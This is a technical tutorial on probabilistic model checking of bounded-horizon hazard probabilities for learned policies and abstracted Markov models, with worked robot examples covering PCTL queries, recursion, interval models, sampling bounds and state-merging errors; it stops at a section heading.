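# Probabilistic Model Checking of Bounded-Horizon Safety Properties for Learned Abstract Dynamics

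## What the hazard query asks and how it is computed

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to do a particular thing. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, states the behaviour of interest as a formula, and gives both to a program called a model checker. The program returns a probability, or a yes or no if the engineer has set a limit on that probability. The randomness may come from noisy sensors, degrading hardware or a distributed protocol that randomises on purpose, which are the examples *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives to motivate the field.

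Researchers also apply the method to learned policies. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and a learned policy is usually a neural network trained by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that rewards cannot express many complex safety requirements, so a policy may earn high reward and still cause occasional collisions.

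A bounded-horizon safety query gives the probability that the system reaches a hazard, meaning a state that the model labels as unsafe, within H steps. The notation is P(F≤H hazard), where F stands for "finally" and H is the horizon. The real policy often acts in a world with too many states to list, so analysts build a small model in which each abstract state stands for many real ones, and they estimate some or all of its probabilities from data. The query computes the hazard probability in this model but does not test whether the model is faithful. The computation is simple enough to do by hand.

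### From a model with choices to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. The probabilities out of any state add up to 1 and depend only on that state. If the past affects the next move, the modeller has to include it in the state. For example, a chain for a car needs speed in every state because braking distance depends on it.

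For example, a mobile robot could have three states: *clear* (no obstacle nearby), *near* (an obstacle nearby), and *hazard* (a collision).

| From | to clear | to near | to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| near | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| hazard | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a convention, because the query concerns the first arrival at a hazard and what the robot does afterwards cannot change the answer.

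The rows in the table already assume a policy. A model of the surroundings alone would be a Markov decision process (MDP), which has one or more actions in each state and a separate row of probabilities for each action. Suppose that the robot in *near* can either turn back, with the row in the table, or hold its course, with a 0.92 chance of staying near and a 0.08 chance of a collision. The probability of a collision is undefined until a policy specifies how the robot chooses between these actions. If the policy assigns one action to each state, the analyst keeps the row for that action and deletes the others, which leaves a Markov chain called the induced chain. The table above is the induced chain for a robot that always turns back.

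Many trained networks output a probability for each action instead of a single choice. Each transition probability in the chain is then a weighted sum over the actions. In Gross and Spieker's example, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3 in one state, and "up" leads to a second state with probability 0.2, so this action contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from the first state to the second. Any other action that can lead to the second state adds its own product.

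*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes how COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to the model checker Storm, builds the chain. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for every new state until it finds no more. This does not require inspecting the network's internals, and a bigger network only makes each query slower. The construction requires a finite set of states and actions, and a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone.

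Keeping only a stochastic policy's most likely action in each state can shrink the model, but it can also change the hazard probability. Gross and Spieker compared this simplification with the full policy on three small games. In Avoidance, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a slippery grid, the simplification reduced the model from 15,625 states to 625, and the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 either way. In Crazy Climber, a wall-climbing game with falling objects, the collision probability was 1 under the full policy but 0 under the simplified one, because the collisions depended on the less likely actions that the simplification removed.

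### Writing the query in PCTL

The usual language for such queries is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. It adds time limits and probabilities to an older logic for statements about branching futures. PCTL has state formulas, such as "hazard", which are true or false in a single state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a whole run of the system. F≤H hazard is a path formula that is true of a run if at least one state from step 0 to step H is a hazard.

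The operator P turns a property of runs into a property of states. P≤0.05 [F≤5 hazard] holds in a state if the runs that start there and reach a hazard within five steps have a total probability of at most 0.05. In PRISM, an open-source model checker whose input syntax Storm also accepts, this formula is `P<=0.05 [ F<=5 "hazard" ]`. PRISM's *Property Specification*, the manual's chapter on queries, also gives a numerical form, `P=? [ F<=5 "hazard" ]`, which returns the probability itself. The numerical form is not strictly part of PCTL, as Gross notes, but it is more useful because the probability it returns can be compared with any threshold.

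People who write safety requirements often prefer the positive version, "stay safe for H steps". In PRISM, the query for H = 5 is `P=? [ G<=5 !"hazard" ]`, where `G` means "globally" and `!` means "not". Every run either reaches a hazard within H steps or stays safe for H steps, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the checker can compute either one.

A score that rates the policy state by state cannot replace either form. A hazard probability depends on which states the policy makes mistakes in and how often runs pass through them, and an accuracy score does not measure either. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model edited the weights of a policy network until the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of test-set states, but the edit also made the policy violate the safety requirement.

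The horizon counts model steps, and a step need not represent a fixed amount of real time. Volk and colleagues use a children's board game as their running example. Each round takes two steps in their model, one to throw the die and one to act on it, so a bound of 10 steps covers 5 rounds. Storm can also count rounds directly, with a counter that goes up by one each time a player throws. Comparing hazard probabilities from two models therefore requires knowing what a step represents in each.

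### The backward recursion

Write xₖ(s) for the probability of reaching a hazard within k steps from state s, and P(s,s′) for the probability of a move from s to s′. Then:

- x₀(s) = 1 if s is a hazard, and 0 otherwise;
- xₖ(s) = 1 if s is a hazard, and otherwise the sum over all s′ of P(s,s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′).

The second line splits a run at its first move. The system moves to s′ with probability P(s,s′), leaving k − 1 steps. Because the chain has no memory, the chance of reaching a hazard from there in the remaining steps is xₖ₋₁(s′). Hazard states keep the value 1 in every pass. Otherwise, the recursion would compute the chance of being in a hazard at exactly step k (F=k in PRISM), which is too low wherever the system can leave a hazard.

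For the robot, the first five passes give these values:

| Steps left | from clear | from near |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 12.00% |
| 3 | 1.08% | 12.75% |
| 4 | 1.66% | 13.30% |
| 5 | 2.24% | 13.82% |

With two steps left in *near*, the collision probability is 0.10 × 1 for colliding immediately, plus 0.20 × 0.10 for staying near and colliding on the next step, plus 0.70 × 0 for moving to *clear*, from which a collision takes at least two steps. The total is 0.12. With two steps left in *clear*, the robot can collide only by going through *near*, which has probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Repeating the calculation up to H = 5 gives collision probabilities of 2.24% from *clear* and 13.82% from *near*.

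Each pass does one multiplication and one addition per transition. The whole query takes H passes, and the program needs to store only the previous column. The Avoidance chain of Gross and Spieker has 892,165 transitions, so a hundred steps take about 89 million multiplications, which is little work for a modern processor. Building and checking the chain took them 1,325 seconds in total, and they describe the checking part as negligible.

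The computation for a bounded query also ends after H passes of the recursion, leaving only rounding error. Without a bound, a checker typically repeats the pass until the numbers settle to within some tolerance, which can affect the result. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's tolerance from one in a million to 0.1, the computed probability of winning their board game was 0.5815 instead of 0.6314.

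The horizon can affect the result more than any other part of the query. From *clear*, the robot's hazard probability rises from 2.24% at 5 steps to 25.2% at 50, 44.4% at 100 and 94.8% at 500. Without a bound it is 1, because the robot can always get near an obstacle again and each visit carries some risk. It would also be 1 for a robot with a tenth of the collision risk per visit, so the unbounded query cannot show which robot is safer. The probability of 1 that Gross and Spieker report for Crazy Climber also comes from an unbounded query, so it does not indicate how soon the collision happens. The start state matters less as the horizon grows. At 5 steps, the hazard probability from *near* is six times that from *clear*, but at 100 steps the probabilities are 51.0% from *near* and 44.4% from *clear*.

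### One start state or several

The recursion computes a value for every state at once, but a safety claim usually needs a single number. There are two common ways to get one.

One option is to average over the start states. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, includes a start distribution in the definition of a Markov chain, which gives the probability that a run begins in each state. If the robot starts in *clear* 90% of the time and in *near* the other 10%, the hazard probability is 0.9 × 2.24% + 0.1 × 13.82% = 3.40%. This is the share of runs that end in a collision within five steps, provided that runs start in those proportions. The 10% of runs that begin in *near* account for about 41% of the collisions.

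The alternative is to use the worst permitted start, which gives 13.82%. This requires a list of the possible starts, but no assumption about how often each one occurs. The drawback is that a single very bad start, however improbable, determines the result for the whole list.

PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* states that for a model with one initial state, the tool reports the value from that state. With several initial states, a `P=?` query returns the range of values over all of them, and a threshold query returns true only if the threshold holds from every one. A model in which both *clear* and *near* are initial would produce the range from 2.24% to 13.82%, and "at most 5%" would be false, although the 90/10 average is well under 5%. PRISM does not weight the initial states. Its *Multiple Initial States* page explains that the modeller declares them by a condition, and any state that satisfies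 the condition counts as initial.

PRISM's filters provide other summaries, but they are easy to misuse in two ways. The filter `avg` takes an unweighted average over the chosen states, which for *clear* and *near* is 8.03%, not the weighted 3.40%. If the analyst omits the argument that selects the states, the filter covers the whole model, including the hazard with its value of 1, and the robot's average becomes 38.7% and its maximum 100%. To get the weighted figure, the analyst can look up the two values separately and combine them in an arithmetic expression, or add an artificial first state that moves to *clear* with probability 0.9 and to *near* with probability 0.1. The second method uses an extra step, so the horizon has to increase from 5 to 6.

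### When the policy or the probabilities are open

So far, the policy and all probabilities were known. If the policy is not fixed, the model is an MDP and the query has two answers, a maximum and a minimum over all policies. The only change to the recursion is that the checker computes the sum for every available action in each state and keeps the largest sum for the maximum or the smallest for the minimum.

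For the robot that may turn back or hold its course in *near*, the five-step hazard probability from *clear* lies between 2.12% and 3.83%. Always turning back gives 2.24% and always holding gives 3.51%. Neither policy reaches an extreme, because the bound makes the safer choice depend on how many steps remain. Holding is safer with one step left, at 8% against 10%, but turning back is safer with two or more left, because holding leaves the robot next to the obstacle for another round. The safest policy therefore turns back until the final step and then holds, so it has to keep track of the steps remaining. Volk and colleagues similarly note that the best policy may need memory when a query has a budget on an accumulated count. Gross points out that without a bound, a memoryless policy is enough to reach either extreme. A bounded minimum can therefore be slightly lower than any memoryless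 network could achieve, which matters when the minimum is used to grade one.

Whether to compute the maximum or minimum probability of a hazard depends on the purpose. When a PRISM user sets an upper limit on this probability in an MDP, the tool compares the limit with the maximum over all policies, so a result of "true" holds for every policy, trained or untrained. This guarantee is strong but often useless. In Avoidance, for example, the maximum is 1, while the trained policy collides with probability 0.84. An analyst can use the minimum to check whether the hazard can still be avoided. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a state as the minimum probability, over all policies, of a safety violation within the next h steps. The risk of an action is the sum of the risks of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities,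 with h − 1 steps left. They use these risks to build a shield, a filter that blocks any action whose risk is above a user-chosen threshold.

When the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain, an interval MDP gives each one a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. Fixing a policy turns the interval MDP into an interval Markov chain. In each pass of the recursion, the checker finds the worst-case probabilities within these limits. It ranks the successor states by their values from the previous pass and gives each its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining probability in order from the highest-valued state, up to each state's upper limit, until none is left.

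Suppose the robot moves from *clear* to *near* with a probability in [0.04, 0.06] and otherwise stays in *clear*. From *near*, it reaches the hazard with a probability in [0.08, 0.12], stays in *near* with one in [0.18, 0.22], and returns to *clear* with one in [0.66, 0.74]. The lower limits out of *near* add up to 0.92, which leaves 0.08 to distribute. To find the worst case, the checker first adds 0.04 to the hazard, which brings it to its limit of 0.12. It adds the other 0.04 to *near*, which reaches 0.22, and *clear* stays at 0.66. Five passes with these worst-case rows give a hazard probability of 3.25% from *clear*. Ranking the successors in the opposite order gives the best case, 1.42%. The limits on the two moves that lead to a collision are only 20% away from the original values, but the upper result is 45% above the original 2.24% because a run has to make both moves and both have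 become more likely.

For an interval Markov chain, PRISM writes the largest and smallest hazard probabilities as `Pmax` and `Pmin`. For an interval MDP, the query specifies max or min twice, first for the choice of policy and then for the choice of probabilities within the intervals. `Pmaxmax` therefore gives the largest hazard probability under any policy. In Volk and colleagues' board game, the best achievable chance of winning is 0.6314 with a fair die. When they widened the probability of each face from 1/6 to a range of 5/36 to 7/36, that chance could be anywhere from 0.4315 to 0.7961.

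The recursion chooses the worst probabilities again in every pass, as if the environment could change its behaviour from one step to the next. If the true probabilities are fixed but unknown, the real range may be narrower than the computed one. Volk and colleagues mention that fixed and changing probabilities give the same result for reaching a set of states without a step limit. With a limit the results can differ, but the recursion does not understate the worst-case risk. For the robot they agree, because *hazard* is always worse than *near* and *near* is never better than *clear*, so the same choice is the worst in every pass.

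### Simulating runs instead

Statistical model checking estimates the hazard probability without recursion. It simulates many runs of H steps and uses the fraction that reach a hazard as the estimate. The open question is how many runs are needed to make the estimate trustworthy.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives an answer that holds whatever the true probability is. For a simple count of this kind it coincides with a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, and *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) sets out the derivation. If p is the true hazard probability and p̂ the fraction in k independent runs, the probability that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). The same holds for an error in the other direction. To keep the total chance of a miss below δ, each side may use up half of it, which leads to

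k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the formula gives 18,445 runs. PRISM offers a simulation method based on the same inequality.

The formula does not depend on the number of states, which makes simulation very attractive for large systems. It does not depend on the horizon either, though longer runs take longer to simulate. Halving the error requires four times as many runs, and an error of 0.001 requires about 1.84 million. An error of 0.01 is not much use for rare hazards. For the robot's 2.24%, it gives a range of 1.24% to 3.24%. The bound is this loose because it must hold for every possible p, including values near one half, where counts vary most. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an older method designed for this kind of count, adapts to the data and is just as sound. If 413 of the 18,445 runs end in a collision, the interval is about 2.0%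 to 2.5%. Small batches can be badly misleading, since a hundred simulated runs from *clear* have about a 10% chance of showing no collision.

A statement of this form is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, meaning that an estimate lies within an error ε of the true value with confidence of at least 1 − δ over the random data. The confidence describes the procedure, not any single estimate. If many analysts each simulated 18,445 fresh runs, on average at least 95% of them would get an estimate within 0.01 of the true value, but none could tell from the estimate alone whether theirs was that close. The chance of a bad estimate is easy to confuse with the probability being estimated. In the robot's case, 2.24% is how often a run ends in a collision, and 5% is the maximum chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.01.

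Simulation needs a fixed policy and exact probabilities, because a program cannot draw a random move from an interval of probabilities or a set of permitted actions. It also averages over the starting states the analyst supplies, so finding the worst case requires a separate batch of runs for each one. However, simulation can be done without the abstract model. An analyst can run the actual policy in the actual environment, or in a detailed simulator, and count the hazards to get a PAC guarantee about that system under the test conditions.

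A model checker verifies properties "against the constructed model", as PRISM's manual puts it, so it cannot check whether that model matches the real system. Suppose the model gives the robot a 0.10 chance of a collision from *near*, but the real chance is 0.12 and the chance of moving from *near* to *clear* is lower by the same amount. This could happen because the modeller merged states that behave differently or had too little data. The real five-step hazard probability from *clear* is then 2.69%, but the checker still reports 2.24%, which is correct for its model. Running it again with greater numerical precision would not reduce the difference.

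## A learned model small enough to check by hand

A model learned from plenty of correctly counted transitions can still give wrong hazard probabilities if one abstract state stands for concrete states that behave differently. A robot with two positions in an aisle is enough to show this, because the true probabilities are easy to see and the learned model has only one row to work out.

### One abstract state for two positions

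The robot drives along an aisle towards a goal, past a shelf that juts out. In state x1 it is far from the shelf, and in x2 it is close. From x1 it moves to x2 with probability 0.5 and to the goal with probability 0.5. From x2 it hits the shelf, which is the hazard, with probability 0.2 and reaches the goal with probability 0.8. A run ends at the hazard or the goal.

A robot that starts in x1 cannot collide on its first step. It has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance of colliding on its second step, after which the run ends. A robot that starts in x2 has a 20% chance of colliding, all of it on the first step.

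Suppose a learner merges x1 and x2 into one abstract state, *aisle*, and counts what happens in 100 runs that all start in x1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the runs split exactly in the expected proportions, with 10 collisions. A real log of this size could easily contain 6 or 14.

| Departures from | Total | stay in aisle | to hazard | to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
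| x2 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| *aisle* (all the learner records) | 150 | 50 | 10 | 90 |

Dividing the last line by 150 gives the learned row: the robot stays in *aisle* with probability 1/3, hits the hazard with probability 1/15 and reaches the goal with probability 3/5. Real learners can merge states just as coarsely. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds models from logs of agents' activities and puts two points in the logs into the same state whenever the same activity led to them, whatever happened earlier.

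The backward recursion then gives the model's hazard probabilities. Without a limit on the horizon, the hazard probability x satisfies x = 1/15 + x/3, so x is 10%.

| Horizon | Learned model | Truth from x1 | Truth from x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 10% | 20% |
| no limit | 10% | 10% | 20% |

For runs from x1, the model is too pessimistic at H = 1 and too optimistic at H = 2, because *aisle* has the same 6.7% chance of a collision on every visit. This spreads the model's collisions over time, with 6.7% on the first step, 2.2% on the second, 0.7% on the third and smaller amounts after that. The real collisions all happen on the second step. At H = 1 the model therefore includes collisions that cannot have happened yet, and at H = 2 it misses the 1.1% it assigns to later steps, which no real run reaches. A safety margin in one direction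 cannot correct this, since the sign of the error depends on the horizon.

For runs from x2, the model underestimates the hazard probability at every horizon, and with no horizon limit its estimate is half the true value. Its estimates don't change with the starting position because it represents both positions as *aisle*. If half the runs began in each position, the true hazard probability would be 15%, but the model would still give 10%.

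More data of the same kind would not help. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that counts from a merged state estimate an average over its concrete states, weighted by how often each one appears in the data. In the aisle the weights are 100/150 for x1 and 50/150 for x2, and 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.2 gives the 1/15 in the learned row. A million runs from x1 would estimate that average precisely, but it is not the hazard probability of either position. The weights also depend on the policy that collected the data, so a retrained policy that ends up close to the shelf more often would need a new row even if the aisle's physics stayed the same.

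### Why the unlimited answer was right for x1

The model's 10% is correct for the start that produced its data. The same is true of any model built from transition counts, however crudely it merges states, as long as every run ends in the goal or the hazard and the learner keeps those two separate from everything else. The proof balances the number of times runs enter a state against the number of times they leave it.

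For an abstract state C, let n(C) be the number of recorded runs that start in C, N(C) the number of departures from C, and N(B,C) the number of moves from B to C. A run gets into C by starting there or by moving there, and it always leaves again, because only the goal and the hazard end a run. So

N(C) = n(C) + the sum over all B of N(B,C).

The learned probability of a move from B to C is P̂(B,C) = N(B,C) / N(B), which turns the equation into

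N(C) = n(C) + the sum over all B of N(B) · P̂(B,C).

If the learned model generates the same number of runs from the same starting states, its expected number of visits to each state satisfies this equation, with the expected visits in place of N. The equation has only one solution, because the model can reach the goal or the hazard from every state in the log by following the rest of some recorded run. The expected visits therefore equal the recorded visits. The expected number of model runs that end in the hazard is the sum of N(B) · P̂(B,hazard) over all states B. Each term equals N(B,hazard), so the sum is the number of recorded collisions.

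The aisle's 150 departures are the 100 starts plus the 50 stays, and 150 × 1/15 = 10 collisions in 100 runs. As the log grows, the recorded fraction of runs that collide approaches the true unlimited hazard probability for the data's start distribution. If half the recorded runs had started in each position, 100 runs would have given 125 departures (25 stays, 15 collisions and 85 arrivals at the goal), and the model's unlimited answer would have been the correct 15%.

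The proof does not apply to a bounded query because it adds up visits over whole runs, regardless of when they happen. A learner can fix this by including the step number in the abstract state. *Aisle at step 0* then has 100 departures, of which 50 stay and none collide, and *aisle at step 1* has 50 departures, of which 10 collide. This model gives 0% for H = 1 and 10% for H = 2, both correct for x1. By the same balancing argument, a model with numbered steps reproduces the fraction of recorded runs that collide within H steps, for every H.

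However, the analyst could have read these fractions directly from the log. A learned model is useful when the log does not contain the answer, for instance when the runs will start elsewhere, last longer than any recorded run, or follow a different policy in some states. The balancing argument does not cover these uses, so they depend on whether the merging was sound.

### When merging is harmless

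Kemeny and Snell stated the condition in their textbook on finite Markov chains. Each abstract state corresponds to a block of concrete states. The chain is lumpable for this division if, for any two blocks B and C, every state in B has the same total probability of moving into C. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) expresses this as a constant row sum in each part of the transition matrix that links two blocks.

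The aisle fails this test for all three destinations. The probability of staying in the block is 0.5 from x1 but 0 from x2. The probability of hitting the shelf is 0 from x1 but 0.2 from x2, and the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5 from x1 but 0.8 from x2.

If the condition holds and no block mixes hazards with other states, the merged model gives the right answer for every horizon and starting state. This follows from the recursion. With no steps left, all states in a block have the same value, 1 for hazards and 0 for the rest. If the states in each block have equal values with k − 1 steps left, then the value of a state with k steps left depends only on its total probability of moving into each block. Lumpability makes these totals equal for all states in the same block, so their values are also equal with k steps left.

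States in a block can have different successors. If the aisle had a left and a right lane, x1-left could lead to x2-left and x1-right to x2-right. A learner could still merge the lanes without error and keep only the distance to the shelf, as long as the probabilities were the same in both lanes.

Such luck is rare because merging states typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes. The next abstract state then depends on more than the current one. *Strong aggregation* identifies finding a suitable division as the main difficulty, even for chains with known probabilities. A learner that records only *aisle* also lacks the separate rows it would need to compare to check a division.

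Kemeny and Snell also studied a weaker condition called weak lumpability. As *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) explains, a chain is weakly lumpable if the merged process is Markov for at least one start distribution, and the merged probabilities may depend on that distribution. The aisle meets this condition, but only if all runs start in x2. Those runs leave the aisle on their first step, so a merged row of 0.2 and 0.8 describes them exactly. If some runs start in x1, the robot can stay in the aisle on the first step but never on the second, so no single merged row can describe both steps.

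The log often contains signs of bad merging. The Chapman-Kolmogorov test compares a model's predictions over several steps with the data over the same number of steps. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields*, which uses counted Markov models for the movement of lithium, calls the test central to the theory of such models. The learned model gives a 1/3 × 1/3 = 11% chance that a robot in the aisle is still there two steps later, or about 17 of the 150 recorded visits, but the log contains no such case. Passing the test is weaker evidence for the answer to a hazard query than failing it is against that answer, because a rare hazard may contribute only a few counts to the comparison.

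Bad merging also undermines the usual confidence formulas. These formulas assume that departures from a state are independent samples, but in the aisle a stay is never followed by another stay. Starre and colleagues prove that samples from merged states can depend on each other when a learner collects them online, and they replace the usual inequalities with ones that allow for this dependence. The new guarantees concern the visit-weighted average, so they still don't account for the difference between x1 and x2.

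### Longer horizons and repeated runs

Even with a perfectly lumpable model, the analyst must still choose a horizon. The *clear*, *near* and *hazard* chain from the previous section shows the effect of that choice better than the aisle does, because it has no goal and its runs continue until a collision. The probability of reaching *hazard* within 100 steps is 44.4% from *clear* and 51.0% from *near*, but within 1,000 steps it is at least 99.7% from either.

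The starting state loses its influence because the robot keeps moving between *clear* and *near*. Among the runs that have not yet collided, the shares in the two states soon settle at about 94% and 6%, wherever the runs began. A robot in *near* has a 10% chance of colliding on the next step, so about 0.6% of the surviving runs then collide at each step. Runs that begin in *near* have a 10% risk on the first step, but their risk falls to 0.6% by the fifth.

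The hazard probability for five steps from *clear* is 2.24%, which already reflects this steady rate, and half of such runs collide within about 118 steps. A risk that looks low over a short horizon can therefore be unacceptable over a working day. An analyst can check for this by dividing the increase in hazard probability at the last step by the share of runs that had survived until then. If that ratio has stopped changing, it also gives the risk per step for longer horizons.

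In the aisle, by contrast, runs from x2 are twice as likely to collide as runs from x1 at any horizon of two or more steps, because most runs reach the goal and end before the difference can disappear. Whether the start distribution still matters at a long horizon therefore depends on how the runs end.

Half of the runs from *clear* collide within 118 steps, which last 59 seconds if the robot makes two decisions a second and almost two hours if it makes one a minute. The length of a step can also reverse which of two models has the higher hazard probability. Suppose that one robot has a 0.6% risk for each one-second step and another has a 3% risk for each ten-second step. At H = 5, the first robot's hazard probability is 3.0% over 5 seconds, and the second's is 14.1% over 50 seconds. Over the same 50 seconds, the first robot's hazard probability is 26.0%, nearly twice the second's.

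If each run has probability p of a collision and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one collision in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 0.01% per run, the chance of at least one collision in 10,000 runs is 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a risk of about one in a million per run.

The 63% figure assumes that the runs are independent. If all robots in a fleet share a faulty sensor calibration, their collisions will tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one may be well below 63%. The expected number of collisions in the 10,000 runs is still one, so if any robot crashes, several may crash for the same reason.

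### How errors in the rows build up

So far the clear/near/hazard chain has had exact probabilities. In a learned model, each row of probabilities is slightly wrong, and these errors affect more steps when the horizon is longer.

Total variation distance is a convenient measure of the error in a row. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two rows assign to any set of next states. Equivalently, it is 1 minus the overlap of the rows, where the overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each next state. The learned row of the aisle and the true row of x1 overlap by 1/3 for staying, 0 for the hazard and 1/2 for the goal. The total overlap is 5/6, so the distance is 1/6.

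Suppose that every row of the learned model is within distance e of the truth. Start the real system and the model in the same state. Because their rows overlap by at least 1 − e, it is possible to draw the two next states together so that each has its correct probability and they agree with probability at least 1 − e. If they agree, the same can be done from the new state. The two runs therefore agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ, and when they agree, either both reach a hazard or neither does. The hazard probabilities of the model and the real system can then differ by at most

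1 − (1 − e)ᴴ,

which is never more than H · e.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for any property that depends on the first H steps, including in systems with infinitely many states. The bound also covers merged states if e is the largest distance between an abstract state's row and the row of any concrete state inside it, where both rows give the probabilities of moving into whole blocks. This condition is an approximate version of lumpability, and it becomes exact lumpability when e = 0. According to *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024), researchers have rarely studied formal error bounds for cases where exact merging is impossible.

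In the aisle, the learned row is 1/6 away from x1's row and 1/3 away from x2's, so e = 1/3. The bound allows an error of 33 percentage points at H = 1 and 56 at H = 2. The largest actual errors are 13 points at H = 1 and 11 at H = 2, both for runs from x2.

The previous section ended with a model that gave the robot a 0.10 chance of a collision from *near* when the real chance was 0.12. That is an error of e = 0.02 in one row. For runs from *clear*, it has these effects:

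| Horizon | Learned model | Truth | Error (points) | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24% | 2.69% | 0.45 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 44.4% | 50.6% | 6.2 | 86.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.2 | 100.0 |

The actual error grows at first, peaks at 6.8 points after about 155 steps, and then shrinks because both probabilities approach 1. The bound keeps growing. It assumes that the row error affects every step, but the robot in this example is near an obstacle only about 6% of the time.

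Using a bound this loose as a guarantee takes a lot of data. To limit the error to one percentage point over 100 steps, e has to be about 0.0001. Guaranteeing this at 95% confidence for one row with three possible next states would take about 240 million independent departures, according to a standard inequality that Starre and colleagues quote.

Bian and Abate's example is a favorable case for the bound, because the horizon is short and they derived the model from known equations instead of data. The model describes the weather at a holiday resort, with rain or no rain each day and a humidity between 0 and 1, which they divide into 1,000 cells. For the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three, the abstract model gives 0.365437 and an exact calculation gives 0.365845, a difference of about 0.0004. Their theorem gives e = 0.002 for this division, which allows an error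 of 0.006 over three days, although they state 0.003 in the example.

A learner has to compare all the states it merges with each other, not only neighbouring ones. Suppose eleven states have one-step hazard probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each is within 0.1 of the next, so a learner that merges any two similar states could put all eleven into one block, even though the first cannot collide on the next step and the last certainly will. Bian and Abate use such a chain to argue against a looser definition of similarity in earlier work. Under that definition, two states can count as similar even if one has probability 0 of reaching a hazard within two steps and the other has probability 1, however small the permitted difference between neighbours.

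A bounded query allows one relaxation. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) describes a form of similarity that restricts the behaviour of two states for only n steps. A query with horizon H depends only on the first H steps, so states that start to differ only after that can share a block.

### Hazards that never appear in the data

The worst case for the bound is also common in practice. Suppose a model has one abstract state besides the hazard, and the log contains 3,000 transitions from that state, none of them to the hazard. The hazard probability estimated from these counts is 0, so the recursion returns 0 for every horizon H, even 10 million.

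This zero comes from choosing the best-fitting chain, not from a counting error. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that the Markov chain most likely to have generated an observed run contains only the states and transitions in that run, ignoring any that are unreachable from the run's first state. A learner that picks this chain therefore omits every hazard that did not occur in the observed run.

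The same 3,000 departures are compatible with a real risk. If each departure independently led to the hazard with probability p, all 3,000 would avoid it with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so that is the upper limit on p at 95% confidence. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of departures. At 0.1% a step, the probability of reaching the hazard is 9.5% within 100 steps and 63% within 1,000.

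Bian and Abate use such a pair of states to prove that their bound is tight. One state never reaches the hazard, and the other reaches it with probability e at each step. After H steps, their hazard probabilities differ by the full bound, 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ. With e = 0.1%, a model that gives a hazard probability of 0 over 100 steps may be wrong by 9.5 percentage points.

The data an analyst needs grows in proportion to the horizon. If the log contains no hazards and q is small, the analyst needs about 3H/q departures to put an upper limit of q on the hazard probability over H steps. For a limit of 1%, that is 30,000 departures at a horizon of 100 steps and 300,000 at 1,000 steps.

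Some learners avoid zero probabilities by adding a small constant to every count, a method known as Laplace smoothing. The model's hazard probability is then positive, but its size depends on the constant the analyst chooses. With 3,000 safe departures and two possible outcomes, adding 1 to each count gives a hazard probability of 3.3% over 100 steps, while adding 0.1 gives 0.33%. Smoothing also requires the analyst to know in advance that the transition to the hazard is possible.

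Merging concrete states makes the zero-count problem worse. The 0.1% limit applies to the mixture of concrete states recorded in the log. If only 100 of the 3,000 departures came from positions close to a shelf, the upper limit on the risk there is about 3% a step, thirty times as high. Runs that start close to the shelf, or a new policy that spends more time there, could face that higher risk while the model still gives a hazard probability of 0.

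## Controllers checked against a known environment: pole balancing and grid pursuit

For many machines, engineers know the equations of motion and train only the policy. The standard example is a pole hinged to a cart, where the equations give the pole's next angle and speed exactly and the policy is a neural network that pushes the cart left or right. Because the model of the machine is not estimated from logged data, a hazard cannot be missing from it merely because it never occurred in the log.

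An analyst who knows the rules can also merge states and still get a guarantee. The aisle model in the previous section failed because the learner averaged two positions into one row. With both rows known, the analyst can keep them as two choices in an MDP and compute the maximum hazard probability. For the aisle this is 20% at every horizon, which is correct for a robot that starts close to the shelf and too high for one that starts far from it, but never too low. Such a model is called an over-approximation because it contains every behaviour of the concrete system, and usually some that the system cannot produce.

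*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this idea to neural controllers whose states are continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. Bacci and Parker call their method MOSAIC ("MOdel SAfe Intelligent Control").

### From boxes of states to an MDP

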